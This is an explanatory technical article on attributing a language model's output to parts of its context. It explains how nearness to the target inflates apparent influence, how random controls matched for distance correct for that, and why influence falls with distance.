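# Distance as a confound in attributing a language model's output to its context, and how matched random controls correct for it

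## What does it mean to say that a piece of context influenced an output?

Context attribution finds which parts of a text led a language model to write what it wrote next. Engineers use it to check whether an answer rests on the documents a user supplied, to find a malicious instruction planted in a web page, and to trace a conclusion back through the model's earlier written reasoning. An attribution method scores each earlier piece of text, and someone then has to decide whether the high scores are meaningful. This is hard because text just before the output tends to affect it more than text far back, so a method that does little more than favour recent text can appear to have found the causes. Judging a method requires a basic understanding of what a language model computes and an exact definition of "influence".

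### What a language model computes

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text, called the context, and assigns a probability to every possible next word. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example "So long and thanks for", after which "all" has a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To generate text, the program draws one word according to these probabilities, appends it to the context and repeats the calculation, so the words it has already generated are part of the context for the next one.

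Strictly, the units are tokens, which are words or parts of words. Most English tokens are whole words, but a twelve-word German title in the same textbook breaks into 27 tokens.

Information passes from earlier tokens to later ones through attention, which an earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes as a weighted sum. The model represents each token as a vector, which is a list of numbers. An attention head compares the current token's vector with itself and with every earlier token's vector, turns the comparisons into positive weights that add up to 1, and sums information from those tokens using these weights. A model has many heads in each of many layers. Each head has its own learned settings, so one may put most of its weight on the previous token and another on a name two pages back.

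Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of a probability, called the log probability. A probability of 1 has a log probability of 0, a probability of 0.5 has one of −0.69, and a probability of 0.05 has one of −3.00. The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its log probability is the sum of their log probabilities. The difference between two log probabilities depends only on the ratio of the probabilities. A drop of 0.69 means the probability halved, whether it fell from 0.8 to 0.4 or from 0.002 to 0.001.

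### Influence as the effect of removal

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, give the usual meaning of the word: tokens influence what a model generates if removing them would substantially affect it. Call the output whose causes we want the target, t, and the earlier piece of text under examination the source, s. Either can be a token, a sentence or a longer passage. The influence of s on t is then

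I(s,t) = log p(t | full context) − log p(t | context without s).

A positive value means the source made the target more likely, a negative value means it made the target less likely, and zero means removing the source didn't change the target's probability. Researchers call the procedure leave-one-out because they remove one source at a time and restore it before removing the next. The model generates no new text during the measurement and only recomputes the probability of the original target.

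In the example sentence "Maria lost her keys so she called a locksmith", the target is "locksmith" and every word counts as one token. Suppose a model gives "locksmith" a probability of 0.40 after the full context. The probabilities here are invented for illustration.

| Word removed | Position from the start | Distance from the target | Probability of "locksmith" without it | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
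| Maria | 1 | 8 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| lost | 2 | 7 | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| her | 3 | 6 | 0.42 | −0.05 |
| keys | 4 | 5 | 0.02 | 3.00 |
| so | 5 | 4 | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| she | 6 | 3 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| called | 7 | 2 | 0.16 | 0.92 |
| a | 8 | 1 | 0.10 | 1.39 |

Removing "keys" cuts the probability by a factor of 20, and the natural logarithm of 20 is 3.00. Removing "a" has the second-largest effect, cutting the probability to a quarter, because "she called locksmith" is poor English. An article would have much the same effect on almost any singular noun that followed it, so its influence is real but has very little to do with locksmiths.

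Papers differ in how they measure influence on a target longer than one token. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) uses the drop in log probability of the whole response. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026), which deals with programs that act over many steps, divides the drop by the number of tokens in the target. If the log probability of a twenty-token sentence drops by 2.0 in total, the influence is 2.0 by the first convention and 0.1 by the second. The choice matters when comparing targets of different lengths.

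"Without s" can also be implemented in more than one way. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) deletes the source's tokens and mentions a placeholder as an alternative. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) needs to reduce a source's contribution gradually. It reports no consensus on how to do that, and does it by weakening the attention the source receives. An influence value is therefore specific to a model, a context and a way of removing text.

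The definition also doesn't capture everything people mean by a cause. If a context gives the same fact twice, removing either copy may change almost nothing, although removing both would change a lot. *Cited but Unused* (2026) tested how well leave-one-out could identify where the claims in a model's answer came from. It scored between 0.541 and 0.667 across six models, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. When the evidence is redundant, a model can still produce the same claim from the remaining passages or from what it learned in training, so the drop in the claim's probability is small whichever source the model used. Leave-one-out measures how much a passage adds to that probability, which doesn't establish where the claim came from.

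Influence is also different from support. Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish contributive attribution, which means finding the text that caused a statement, from corroborative attribution, which means finding text that supports it. If a model misreads a date in its context and writes a false sentence as a result, the date should have a high influence on the sentence even though nothing in the context supports it.

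### Other ways to score a source

Leave-one-out takes a lot of compute, because a context of n tokens requires n runs of the model beyond the original one. Liaw and colleagues prove that if the output changes smoothly enough as sources fade out, the number of runs needed depends on the acceptable error, not on the length of the context. Most researchers have instead turned to scores that take less compute, or to interventions that suit long texts better.

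Attention weight is the measure of influence that takes the least extra computation, since the model computes it anyway. A source's score is the weight that the attention heads place on it while the model produces the target, often averaged over all heads and layers. In Cohen-Wang and colleagues' tests of ContextCite, this average did nearly as well as ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did badly on Phi-3-mini. A later method, AT2, from Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, learns how much to count each head from the measured effects of removing sources.

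A gradient measures how fast the target's log probability would change if the numbers representing the source changed very slightly. One backward pass through the model computes it for every source. But because the gradient describes only very small changes, it can be a poor guide to what happens when the source is removed. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a course page on attribution, warns of saturation, in which the gradient is near zero for a token that matters.

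Two further methods come from work on reasoning traces, the step-by-step text that some models write before answering. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) suppress attention to one sentence in every head and layer, without removing any text. They then measure how far the model's predictions shift at each later token, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. They also use resampling, in which they generate 100 continuations that start before a given sentence, so that the model writes something else in its place, and 100 that keep it, and compare the final answers. They count only replacements that differ enough in meaning from the original.

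Attention suppression is meant to measure the direct effect of one sentence on another, while resampling lets everything downstream change and so measures the total effect, including whatever passes through the sentences in between. Across 20 traces, the two sets of sentence-to-sentence scores had an average rank correlation of 0.20. Bogdan and colleagues consider that substantial given the noise and the methods' different aims, but a sentence that ranks high by one measure can easily rank low by the other.

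The last approach fits a linear model to the results of many ablations, which are removals made to measure their effect. ContextCite removes random subsets of the sources, records the probability of the original response each time, and fits a regression with one weight per source. The fit pushes most weights to zero, because a statement usually depends on only a few sources. In one example, Cohen-Wang and colleagues needed 32 ablations for a context of 98 sentences, two of which had most of the effect. The linear model assumes that the effects of separate removals add up, which is not true when passages are redundant.

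Attention weights, gradients and regression weights estimate influence. Leave-one-out, attention suppression and resampling intervene on the source and measure the resulting change, but each defines removing the source differently.

### Distance, position and adjacency

Distance is how far back from the target a source lies, counted in tokens or sentences. The unit just before the target is at distance 1, and only that unit is adjacent to the target. Position is a unit's place counted from the start of the text.

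For a single target, distance and position give the same information, because a source at position j is T − j away from a target at position T. In the locksmith sentence, T is 9, so the two middle columns of the table add up to 9 in every row. We therefore can't tell from that target alone whether a word scored low because it was far from "locksmith" or because it was at the beginning. The same problem arises when we score the steps of one reasoning trace by their effect on its final answer.

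When there are many targets, a source's distance from the target does not determine its position in the text. A source at distance 5 is at position 4 when the target is the ninth token and at position 95 when the target is the hundredth. The token at position 4 is 5 tokens away from the first of those targets and 96 away from the second. A researcher can therefore hold either distance or position fixed and vary the other. This is useful because some effects depend only on position. For example, the opening token of a text can receive heavy attention however far away the target is.

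Adjacency should have its own name because the step from distance 1 to distance 2 can be much larger than the steps that follow. In *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, Oskin (2026) measured where all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B attended, leaving out tokens that receive attention without passing on content. The previous token received 8.1 percent of the attention, and the seven tokens before it received 18.1 percent together, or about 2.6 percent each.

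Which pieces of text count as adjacent depends on the unit. The sentence just before the target sentence is one sentence away, but its first word may be forty tokens away. Excluding the nearest pairs from an analysis also doesn't eliminate differences in distance. For one of their attention measures, Bogdan and colleagues averaged only over pairs of sentences at least four apart, to focus on distant connections. This excludes adjacent sentences, but one remaining pair may be five sentences apart and another eighty.

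### How distance becomes a confound

A confound is a variable that affects the outcome and also differs between the groups being compared, so the groups show a difference even if the property of interest has no effect. Here the outcome is measured influence, and the groups are the sources a method picked and a comparison set of other sources. Distance from the target affects influence. If the method also tends to pick sources near the target, while the comparison sources come from anywhere in the text, then distance differs between the groups and is a confound.

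In the locksmith sentence, a rule can seem to identify influential words using position alone. Suppose the rule marks the last two words before any target as important, whatever they are. It picks "called" and "a", whose average influence is 1.15, while the other six words average 0.60. The words it picks have nearly twice the average influence of the rest, even though they don't include "keys".

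The same thing happens on a larger scale. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that sources near the target have an average influence of 1.0 and sources further back 0.2, and that within each group the method selects no better than chance. If 80 percent of the selected sources are near, the average influence of the selection is 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.84. If 10 percent of all sources in the text are near, the average for sources drawn at random from the whole text is 0.1 × 1.0 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28. The method appears to find sources with three times the usual influence, but it has no advantage over random sources with the same mix of near and far.

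The comparison misleads only if influence declines with distance and the method chooses nearer sources than the comparison does. If both sets of sources lay at the same distances, the method would gain nothing from nearness, however steep the decline. Methods built on raw attention plausibly choose nearer sources, because in Oskin's count about half of the attention in 2,048-token windows stayed within 64 tokens of the current token.

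The problem appears in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026), which compared inserting function tokens, such as articles and punctuation, at boundaries in the text with inserting controls at random positions. The paper acknowledges that the differences it observed partly reflect where the tokens were inserted as well as which tokens they were, and that controls at matched positions would separate the two effects.

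## How quickly does influence fall with distance?

The proximity profile, L(d), is the average influence of all sources at distance d. With it, a researcher can compare a high-scoring source with ordinary text at the same distance. Some published profiles use other measures instead of influence as defined above, such as attention, gradients, or how much a model's predictions worsen when text is missing or scrambled.

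### Early measurements

In *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*, Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018) studied an LSTM, an older kind of language model that reads one word at a time and keeps a running summary of what it has read. They trained it normally, on Wall Street Journal articles or Wikipedia, and altered the context only at test time. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log probability per token. A 1 percent rise in perplexity means the average log probability fell by about 0.01.

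"Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away" first cut the context to the most recent n tokens. Perplexity came within about 1 percent of its full-context value at 150 tokens for news articles and 250 for Wikipedia. The often-quoted figure of 200 tokens comes from these results, and it averages over very different target words. The model relied on only the last 10 tokens to predict a determiner such as "the", but needed more than 200 to predict infrequent words.

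Khandelwal and colleagues then shuffled or reversed the words in 20-token stretches at various distances. This made the model's predictions much worse within the last 20 tokens and had far less effect beyond them. Scrambling everything more than 50 tokens back had almost no effect. To test whether the model was ignoring distant text, they also replaced the distant words with a random passage of the same length. Replacement hurt predictions more than shuffling did, so the model was still using the distant words but made little use of their order.

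In the drop test, deleting all the content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs) more than 5 tokens from the target raised perplexity by about 65 percent, compared with 17 percent for deleting the same number of tokens at random. These increases correspond to drops in log probability of 0.50 and 0.16 per token. Deleting the function words raised perplexity about as much as deleting random tokens. The random control was necessary because deleting more words raises perplexity more, whatever the words are. It matched the number of deleted tokens but not their distances from the target.

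Early transformers, the attention-based models that replaced LSTMs, behaved similarly. *Multi-scale Transformer Language Models* (2020) reports that shuffling the first 256 tokens of a 512-token text barely changed the probabilities of tokens more than 50 tokens past the shuffled part. According to *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?* (2021), long contexts helped transformers, but mainly through content words and which words appeared near them.

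Current models can read much further back. Oskin hid an item in a long document and asked Mistral-7B about it from 32,000 tokens away. The model answered correctly about nine times in ten if the question repeated the item's own word, and almost never if the question only described it. Such tests show how far back a model can find information when the answer depends on one distant sentence, but they don't measure the average influence of text at that distance, which is usually tiny.

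### Where attention goes

Oskin took the census of attention in Mistral-7B on 100 windows of text from four novels. About 60 percent of the raw attention went to attention sinks, which are tokens that receive attention but pass on little content. A head's attention weight has to go somewhere even when no token is useful, and putting it on a sink is harmless.

The table shows how the rest of the attention is distributed by distance, with the share per token calculated from Oskin's figures. Distances count back from the token the model is processing, which is the one just before the token it predicts, so the distance from the predicted token is one greater.

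| Tokens back | Share of non-sink attention | Tokens in the band | Share per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the token itself) | 7.2% | 1 | 7.2% |
| 1 | 8.1% | 1 | 8.1% |
| 2–8 | 18.1% | 7 | 2.6% |
| 9–16 | 6.4% | 8 | 0.80% |
| 17–64 | 12.7% | 48 | 0.26% |
| 65 or more | 35.7% | about 1,000 | about 0.036% |

The current token and the 64 before it get 52.5 percent of the influence. Another 35.7 percent goes to tokens further back, split between content words (18.4 points) and function tokens such as commas and articles (17.3 points). The remaining 11.7 percent goes to tokens that Oskin sorted by role instead of distance, such as sentence openings, numbers and earlier occurrences of the current word.

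The last row depends on the number of far tokens, which varies from none to nearly 2,000 as the model moves through a window. If there are 1,000 on average, each gets 0.036 percent of the attention, and if there are 1,500, each gets 0.024 percent. In both cases, the far tokens together get more than four times as much attention as the previous token, but a single far token gets less than a two-hundredth as much.

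These shares measure attention, which is not the same as influence. The sinks are the clearest example of the difference, but Oskin found another among the far tokens. For each group of tokens, Oskin took 16 heads that attend to it and turned them into a copying rule, which finds the place these heads attend to and predicts whatever followed the current word there. Oskin added each rule to a simple word-based forecaster and measured how much more often the forecaster's prediction matched the model's first choice. The rule for far content words added about 1.6 percentage points, while the rule for far function tokens added at most 0.14, although those tokens get nearly as much attention.

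The rules for the token itself and the previous token added even less, at most 0.08 points. Nearby tokens may still be important, because the test only detects copying and they can contribute in other ways, for instance through grammar. Oskin also didn't switch off any heads in the census, so the census doesn't show how much the predictions would change without them.

### Influence per token and in total

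Barenholtz (2026), in *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language*, measured changes in prediction directly, mainly with Llama-3.1-8B. The targets were 30-token passages from the middle of documents. Barenholtz gave the model no context, then the last token, the last 2, the last 4 and so on up to 1,024, and recorded the perplexity of the target each time. The gain per token from extending the context from c₁ to c₂ tokens is

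(perplexity with c₁ tokens − perplexity with c₂ tokens) / (c₂ − c₁).

In an invented example, perplexity falls from 20.00 to 18.72 when the context grows from 256 to 512 tokens, a gain of 1.28 / 256 = 0.005 per token. Barenholtz measured this gain, repeated the measurement with the context words in random order, and subtracted the second result from the first. This matters because perplexity also falls with context length on meaningless random tokens, in a curve that looks much like the one for real text.

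The remaining influence, which depends on word order, fell roughly as 1/d, where d is the distance in tokens. A token 200 back had about a tenth of the influence of a token 20 back. The pattern held from about 10 tokens back to nearly 1,000, across ten collections of written and spoken text in seven languages. Barenholtz writes the curve as d to the power −α and found an average α of 1.04, with individual collections between 0.75 and 1.31. With log probabilities instead of perplexity, the average α was 1.18, a somewhat steeper fall. These collections contain only prose and speech, so a researcher studying reasoning traces would need to measure the falloff in those traces separately.

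The 1/d decline need not contradict the earlier finding that word order stops mattering after 50 tokens, because Barenholtz scrambled the whole context, near and far together. When a further test scrambled only one distant stretch, the effect fell more steeply, with an exponent of about 1.3. The order of words inside a distant passage matters little by itself, and the slower 1/d decline describes what the model gains as an intact context gets longer.

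A 1/d profile has a consequence that is easy to miss. Suppose L(d) is exactly 1/d, in arbitrary units.

| Distance | Tokens | Average influence per token | Total for the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 10 | 0.293 | 2.93 |
| 11–100 | 90 | 0.025 | 2.26 |
| 101–1,000 | 900 | 0.0026 | 2.30 |

The average token in the furthest band has less than a hundredth of the influence of the average token in the nearest, but the band as a whole contributes almost as much because it has 90 times as many tokens. With an exponent of 1.18, each tenfold band of distance would add about two-thirds as much as the one before it. Distant context can therefore matter as a whole even when almost no individual distant token does. Attribution methods score individual sources, so the relevant comparison is with the per-token profile, or the per-sentence profile if the sources are sentences.

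The totals are also only a guide to the effect of deleting a whole band, because when passages are redundant, the effects of removing each one separately don't sum to the effect of removing them all together.

Bins also have to be narrow near the target, where the profile is steep, but can be wider further back. If a researcher put distances 1 to 64 in a single bin, the average influence under the same 1/d profile would be 0.074. A token at distance 2 with an influence of 0.5, which is typical for that distance, would then look nearly seven times as influential as the average token in its bin.

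A profile can sometimes be estimated without removing any context. If a model predicts the 100th token of a text better than the 90th, on average over many texts, the ten extra tokens at the far end of its context must have helped. *Forgetting Transformer* (2025) gives this argument and states its assumption, that tokens at the two positions are equally hard to predict. This may not hold for ordinary documents, where an opening paragraph can be easier or harder to predict than what follows. The paper used data in which each sequence had been shifted by a random amount to remove such differences.

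Averages also hide how much targets differ. *Short-Context Dominance* (Vakilian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures the shortest stretch of recent text from which a model can still predict the next token correctly and confidently. With 1,000 to 7,000 tokens of context available, the last 96 tokens were enough in 75 to 80 percent of cases. These cases include only tokens that the model predicted correctly with the full context, which leaves out many of the hard ones. Many more cases needed a long context when the short context had to closely reproduce all of the model's next-token probabilities. Average influence can fall slowly with distance even if most targets need almost nothing from far back, as long as a minority need a great deal.

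Barenholtz also applied leave-one-out to single sentences. Removing a sentence made the target harder to predict in about 90 percent of cases when the sentence was within 32 tokens of the target, and in 55 to 60 percent when it was more than 500 tokens back. If removal helped or hurt prediction at random, the figure would be 50 percent. A single distant sentence with a small positive influence is therefore hard to tell from noise.

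### Exceptions to a smooth fall

In some profiles, influence rises again at the greatest distances. In *Fine-grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution*, Proietti, Capobianco and Toneva (2026) compared the words that help a model predict a reader's brain activity with the words that help it predict the next word. For next-word prediction they used integrated gradients, which add up the gradient as a word's vector grows from zero to its actual value. They took the highest-scoring words that together made up 60 percent of the total score, and counted how often the words at each distance were among them. The counts peaked sharply at the most recent words, with a smaller peak at the very start of the window, more than 600 words back.

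The height of that second peak is the proportion of words at that distance that made the list, not the size of their scores. Few examples had contexts long enough to reach the greatest distances, so the peak adds little to the total. It also varies with the method. For Mamba-1.4B, the peak was missing under integrated gradients but appeared under two other gradient methods. Llama3.2-1B instead had peaks at scattered distances, which disappeared with shorter contexts.

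Proietti and colleagues checked their scores by replacing the top-scoring words, which made the next word much harder to predict. Replacing the same number of randomly chosen words had little effect. But the top-scoring words cluster near the word being predicted, while most words chosen at random from a context of over 600 words are far from it, so distance alone could explain part of the difference.

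Barenholtz's sentence removals offer some evidence on whether the start of a text is influential because of what it says. They covered many targets, so they could separate a sentence's position in the text from its distance to the target. After subtracting the average influence at each exact distance, Barenholtz found no extra influence for opening sentences in TED talks. In fiction, the first one or two sentences had a little extra influence, about 0.05, an order of magnitude below the influence of an average sentence. Barenholtz suggests that opening sentences introduce characters and things the story returns to.

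Attention sinks could explain some of the difference between these results, since many sinks are also at the start. Deleting the first sentence doesn't necessarily remove the sink, because another token can become the sink instead. Oskin's census can't show whether there is a peak at the start, because it excludes the first 64 positions of every window as sinks, along with newlines and any token that receives more than 5 percent of a window's attention.

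Copying is an exception in which it is easier to see what the distant text contributes. The attention heads that account for most of Mistral-7B's use of distant text find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came after it. In *Great Expectations*, for example, the model completes "said the" with "sergeant", which it finds in a similar phrase hundreds of tokens earlier. Oskin examined the cases in which these heads were right and a rule based on the longest matching phrase was wrong. The median distance to the copied word was 72 tokens in one half of the novels and 127 in the other, and a tenth of the copies reached back roughly 700 to 870 tokens or more. The 2018 LSTM could hardly copy from distant text. For words that had appeared only in its distant context, deleting those earlier appearances raised perplexity by 2 percent, while deleting all the distant text raised it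 by 12 percent.

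## Why does nearby text have more influence?

Nearby text would have more influence on average even if researchers could measure influence perfectly. Words close together carry more information about each other than words far apart, so a good predictor has to rely more on recent text. The model's architecture also makes it easier for recent tokens to affect the prediction, regardless of what they are. Some scoring methods exaggerate the effect further.

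### Mutual information between words

Mutual information measures how much one word helps in predicting another. For words at a given distance, it is the average of

log [ P(x, y) / (P(x) P(y)) ]

over all pairs of words x and y at that distance. P(x, y) is the probability of the pair, and P(x) and P(y) are the probabilities of the two words separately. If the words are independent, the average is zero. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. The fraction in the formula equals P(y | x) / P(y), where P(y | x) is the probability of y given x. Mutual information is therefore the average influence that x would have on y if x were a perfect predictor's only context.

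How fast mutual information falls with distance depends on how the text was generated. *Criticality in Formal Languages and Statistical Physics* (Lin and Tegmark, 2016) compares two simple ways of generating a sequence of symbols. One is a Markov chain, in which each symbol depends only on the one before it. Lin and Tegmark prove that mutual information in a Markov chain falls exponentially at long distances, apart from special cases such as chains that cycle forever. Each extra step shrinks it by roughly the same factor.

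A hierarchical grammar (a probabilistic context-free grammar) instead starts with one symbol, replaces it with several, replaces each of those in turn, and so on, much as a sentence divides into clauses, phrases and words. Mutual information can then fall as a power law, in proportion to d^−k for some constant k. Under a power law, doubling the distance always divides the information by the same factor, whether from 5 to 10 or from 500 to 1,000.

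A small example with only two symbols, A and B, shows how the chain and the grammar differ. In the chain, each symbol repeats the previous one with probability 0.9. In the grammar, two new symbols replace each old one, and each copies its parent with probability 0.9. Two symbols separated by s copying steps match with probability (1 + 0.8ˢ) / 2. In the chain, s is the distance between the symbols, but in the grammar it is the number of links from one symbol up to their nearest shared ancestor and down to the other. In the grammar, if we measure from the first symbol in the sequence, s grows by only 2 each time the distance doubles.

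| Distance | Steps in the chain | Information in the chain (bits) | Links in the grammar | Information in the grammar (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.53 | 2 | 0.32 |
| 8 | 8 | 0.020 | 8 | 0.020 |
| 64 | 64 | 3 × 10⁻¹³ | 14 | 0.0014 |
| 512 | 512 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 20 | 0.0001 |

In the grammar, each eightfold increase in distance divides the information by about 15. In the chain, the symbols are practically independent well before distance 64.

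Real text behaves more like the grammar. Lin and Tegmark found that the mutual information between characters in English and French text falls roughly as a power law with distance. A Markov chain with a longer memory could imitate this curve in principle, but it would need an infeasible number of parameters. It would need more than 26^100 to close a bracket opened more than 100 characters earlier.

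Their curves are for pairs of characters, not words, and some of the long-range information has little to do with ordinary prose. It seems to come mainly from markup in the Wikipedia sample and from poems in the French sample. Still, a power law is consistent with Barenholtz's finding that a model's use of context falls roughly as 1/d, where d is distance.

Grammar also keeps related words close together. In "Maria lost her keys so she called a locksmith", eight grammatical links connect the nine words, such as those from "a" to "locksmith" and from "called" to "locksmith". On a standard analysis, linked words are 1.9 words apart on average, compared with 3.3 for two words picked at random from a nine-word sentence. The links that matter for choosing an article or a verb ending are mostly short, which fits the finding by Khandelwal and colleagues that an LSTM needed only ten tokens of context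 to predict words like "the".

A distant word can have less influence in a full context than its mutual information with the target suggests, because closer words may already supply the same information. In the two-symbol chain, which is an extreme case, the symbol at distance 2 has 0.32 bits of mutual information with the target, but removing it does not affect a perfect predictor that can see the symbol at distance 1. Removing the symbol at distance 1 raises the average prediction loss by 0.21 bits instead of 0.53, because the symbol at distance 2 supplies some of the same information. Influence can therefore fall faster with distance than mutual information does.

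Influence falls even more steeply with distance if the model hasn't fully learned the long-range patterns. Lin and Tegmark trained an LSTM on Wikipedia and found that the text it generated had about as much mutual information as the original at very short distances, but significantly less at long ones.

### The direct path and the causal mask

Each layer of a transformer adds its result to a token's existing vector instead of replacing it, which is called a residual connection. The model then predicts the next token from the final vector of the last token in the context.

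The last token before the target, at distance 1, contributes to the prediction even if no attention head gives it any weight, because its vector is already at the position from which the model makes the prediction. Every other token can contribute only if attention carries information from it to the last token, in one step or several.

The causal mask, which lets each token attend only to itself and to earlier tokens, works in the opposite direction. Information from the first token can enter the vector of every later token, and each of those can pass it on in the next layer. Information from the second-to-last token can go only to the last one. The more layers a model has, the more routes lead from the beginning of the text to the prediction.

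*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) combines the two effects in a simplified model of an untrained transformer. In each layer, a token keeps a share 1 − α of its own vector, and the remaining share α is a plain average over the vectors of that token and all earlier ones. A plain average approximates attention well in a network with random weights, because nothing in the network systematically favors one token over another. The table shows how much of the last token's final vector comes from each token in a four-token context after two layers, without residual connections (α = 1) and with them (α = 0.5).

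| Token | Distance from the target | Share without residual connections | Share with residual connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 52% | 26% |
| 2 | 3 | 27% | 19% |
| 3 | 2 | 15% | 16% |
| 4 | 1 | 6% | 39% |

The residual connections raise the last token's share from 6 to 39 percent but barely raise the share of the token at distance 2, which ends up the smallest. In this simplified transformer, influence is therefore high at distance 1, drops sharply at distance 2, and then rises with distance towards the start of the text. The gradual fall in real models must have another source.

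Chowdhury tested the prediction on a real architecture, the 24-layer Qwen2-0.5B, with random, untrained weights and contexts of 2,048 tokens. For each input token, Chowdhury measured the size of the gradient of the model's final vector, instead of the gradient of a log probability. The gradient spiked at the last token, rose broadly towards the start and was low in between, with the highest value about 100 times the lowest.

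In the trained version of the same model, the spike spread backwards over the last 10 to 15 percent of the context, or roughly 200 to 300 tokens, and the ratio of highest to lowest grew to about 1,000. Training therefore widened the preference from a single token to recent text in general. It also added peaks that depend on content. When Chowdhury joined 300-token excerpts from different documents, only the trained model had peaks at the joins.

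The direct path must exist because of how transformers are built, but its size after training is less certain. Chowdhury's simplified model leaves out the parts of each layer that process tokens one at a time, and the comparison before and after training covers only one small model.

### Positional encodings

An attention head computes a query vector from the current token and a key vector from each token it can attend to. The score for a token is the dot product of the query and that token's key, which is large when the two vectors point the same way. The head exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their sum to get the attention weights. This calculation doesn't depend directly on the distance between tokens, so most models add a positional encoding that does.

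ALiBi (attention with linear biases) is the simplest to analyse. It subtracts m × distance from every score, where m is a fixed slope. After exponentiation, this multiplies a token's weight by e^(−m × distance). With a slope of 0.1, a token 30 places back gets 14 percent of the weight of an equally well-matched token 10 places back. This preference for recent text is part of the formula, so the model has it before any training.

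Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, tested how much of a trained model's profile such features can explain. For five models that use ALiBi, they calculated how influence would spread if attention ignored content completely. They used only the causal mask, the ALiBi slopes and the measured strength of attention relative to the residual connection in each layer of the trained models. They compared the result with gradients averaged over 1,000 web texts of 256 tokens each.

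The mismatch is the average distance, as a fraction of the text's length, that influence would have to move to turn one profile into the other. It was between 0.02 and 0.15. Leaving the residual connections out of the calculation raised it to at least 0.61, because nearly all the influence was then assigned to the first token.

The close match shows that content isn't needed to explain the broad shape of the profile. But the measure is not very sensitive to changes close to the target, where the profile is steepest. Moving all the influence from distance 1 to distance 8 would change the mismatch by only 7/255, or about 0.03. Herasimchyk and colleagues found more direct evidence by rescaling the output of attention relative to the residual connection in six models. The influence of early and recent tokens shifted in the predicted direction in all 24 comparisons.

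Rotary positional encoding (RoPE) is more common in current models, and its effect is harder to establish. RoPE splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and treats each pair as an arrow on a plane. It rotates every arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position, so the angle between a query arrow and a key arrow depends on the distance between their tokens. The fastest pair turns by 1 radian (about 57 degrees) per token and the slowest by about 1/10,000 of a radian.

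Su and colleagues, who introduced RoPE, argued that it makes attention decay with distance. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, object that this argument assumes queries and keys that are constant vectors, for example with every entry equal to 1. Rotation can only lower the attention score when a query and a key already point the same way, but it can bring them closer together when they start out pointing in different directions, so the score can rise with distance.

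In the fastest pair, when the query and key arrows start out aligned, the score is proportional to the cosine of the distance. It is 1.00 for the current token, 0.54 for the token before it and −0.42 for the one before that. If training turns the key arrow by 1 radian relative to the query, the highest score moves to the previous token, and a larger turn moves it further back. In the slowest pair, aligned arrows still score 0.995 of the maximum at a distance of 1,000 tokens, so distance has almost no effect.

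Barbero and colleagues prove that for any query and any chosen distance, some key makes attention highest at exactly that distance. They also prove that if the entries of queries and keys are independent random numbers from a normal distribution, the expected score is zero at every distance, so on average scores do not decay with distance. Chowdhury's experiment agrees with the second result. Removing RoPE from the untrained Qwen2 network left the influence profile almost unchanged, with a rank correlation of 0.99.

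The results show that RoPE doesn't force attention to decay with distance. Attention in trained models may still decay, because their queries and keys are neither constant nor random. In Gemma 7B, Barbero and colleagues found that most heads rely mainly on the slow pairs, which distance barely affects. A few heads rely on the fast pairs and attend to the current or previous token, regardless of what that token is. Barbero and colleagues also prove that a head without positional encoding can't learn such a pattern. RoPE therefore lets a model learn strictly local heads, but whether it does so depends on training.

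### Untrained models and random text

Two comparisons can help separate the causes. Feeding a model random tokens removes the statistics of language from the input, and testing it before training keeps them out of its weights. Removing them from both requires running an untrained model on random tokens.

In *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention*, Dawes, Alonso and colleagues (2026) ran this combination on hybrid models. These models alternate between layers that attend only to a window of recent tokens and global layers that attend to the whole context but have no positional encoding. Dawes and colleagues wanted to know how the global layers can distinguish near tokens from far ones. The open-weight model Kimi K3 has a similar design to the hybrid models they studied.

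Their explanation starts with the layers that attend only to a window of recent tokens. In an untrained model, a layer with a 64-token window outputs roughly the average of the last 64 tokens at each position. Neighbouring outputs share 63 of their 64 terms, so they are very similar. Outputs 32 tokens apart share half their terms, and outputs 64 or more apart share none, so similarity falls linearly with distance up to 64 tokens. A global layer can't create such a clear pattern, because it averages over all the tokens so far. At position 1,000, its output shares 99 percent of its terms with the output ten tokens earlier. Once the window layers have made nearby vectors similar, training can adjust the global layers' queries and keys so that similar vectors get high scores.

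Dawes and colleagues tested this on models with 120 million and 350 million parameters, using 48 sequences of 8,192 tokens. They repeated the analysis with tokens drawn uniformly at random from the vocabulary, because the structure of real language could have produced the similarity. The bias toward nearby tokens was present on random tokens before any training, and grew with training and depth.

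However, the effect they found before training was similarity between vectors, not influence on a prediction. On natural text, the attention scores of the global layers hardly depended on distance at first and came to favour recent tokens only during training. On random tokens, the trained models' scores favoured recent tokens less consistently, and mostly in models with small windows. The architecture provides a signal of nearness from the start, but a model has to learn to use it. Nearness is useful in natural language, which makes up the training text, so language probably affects how the model learns to use the signal.

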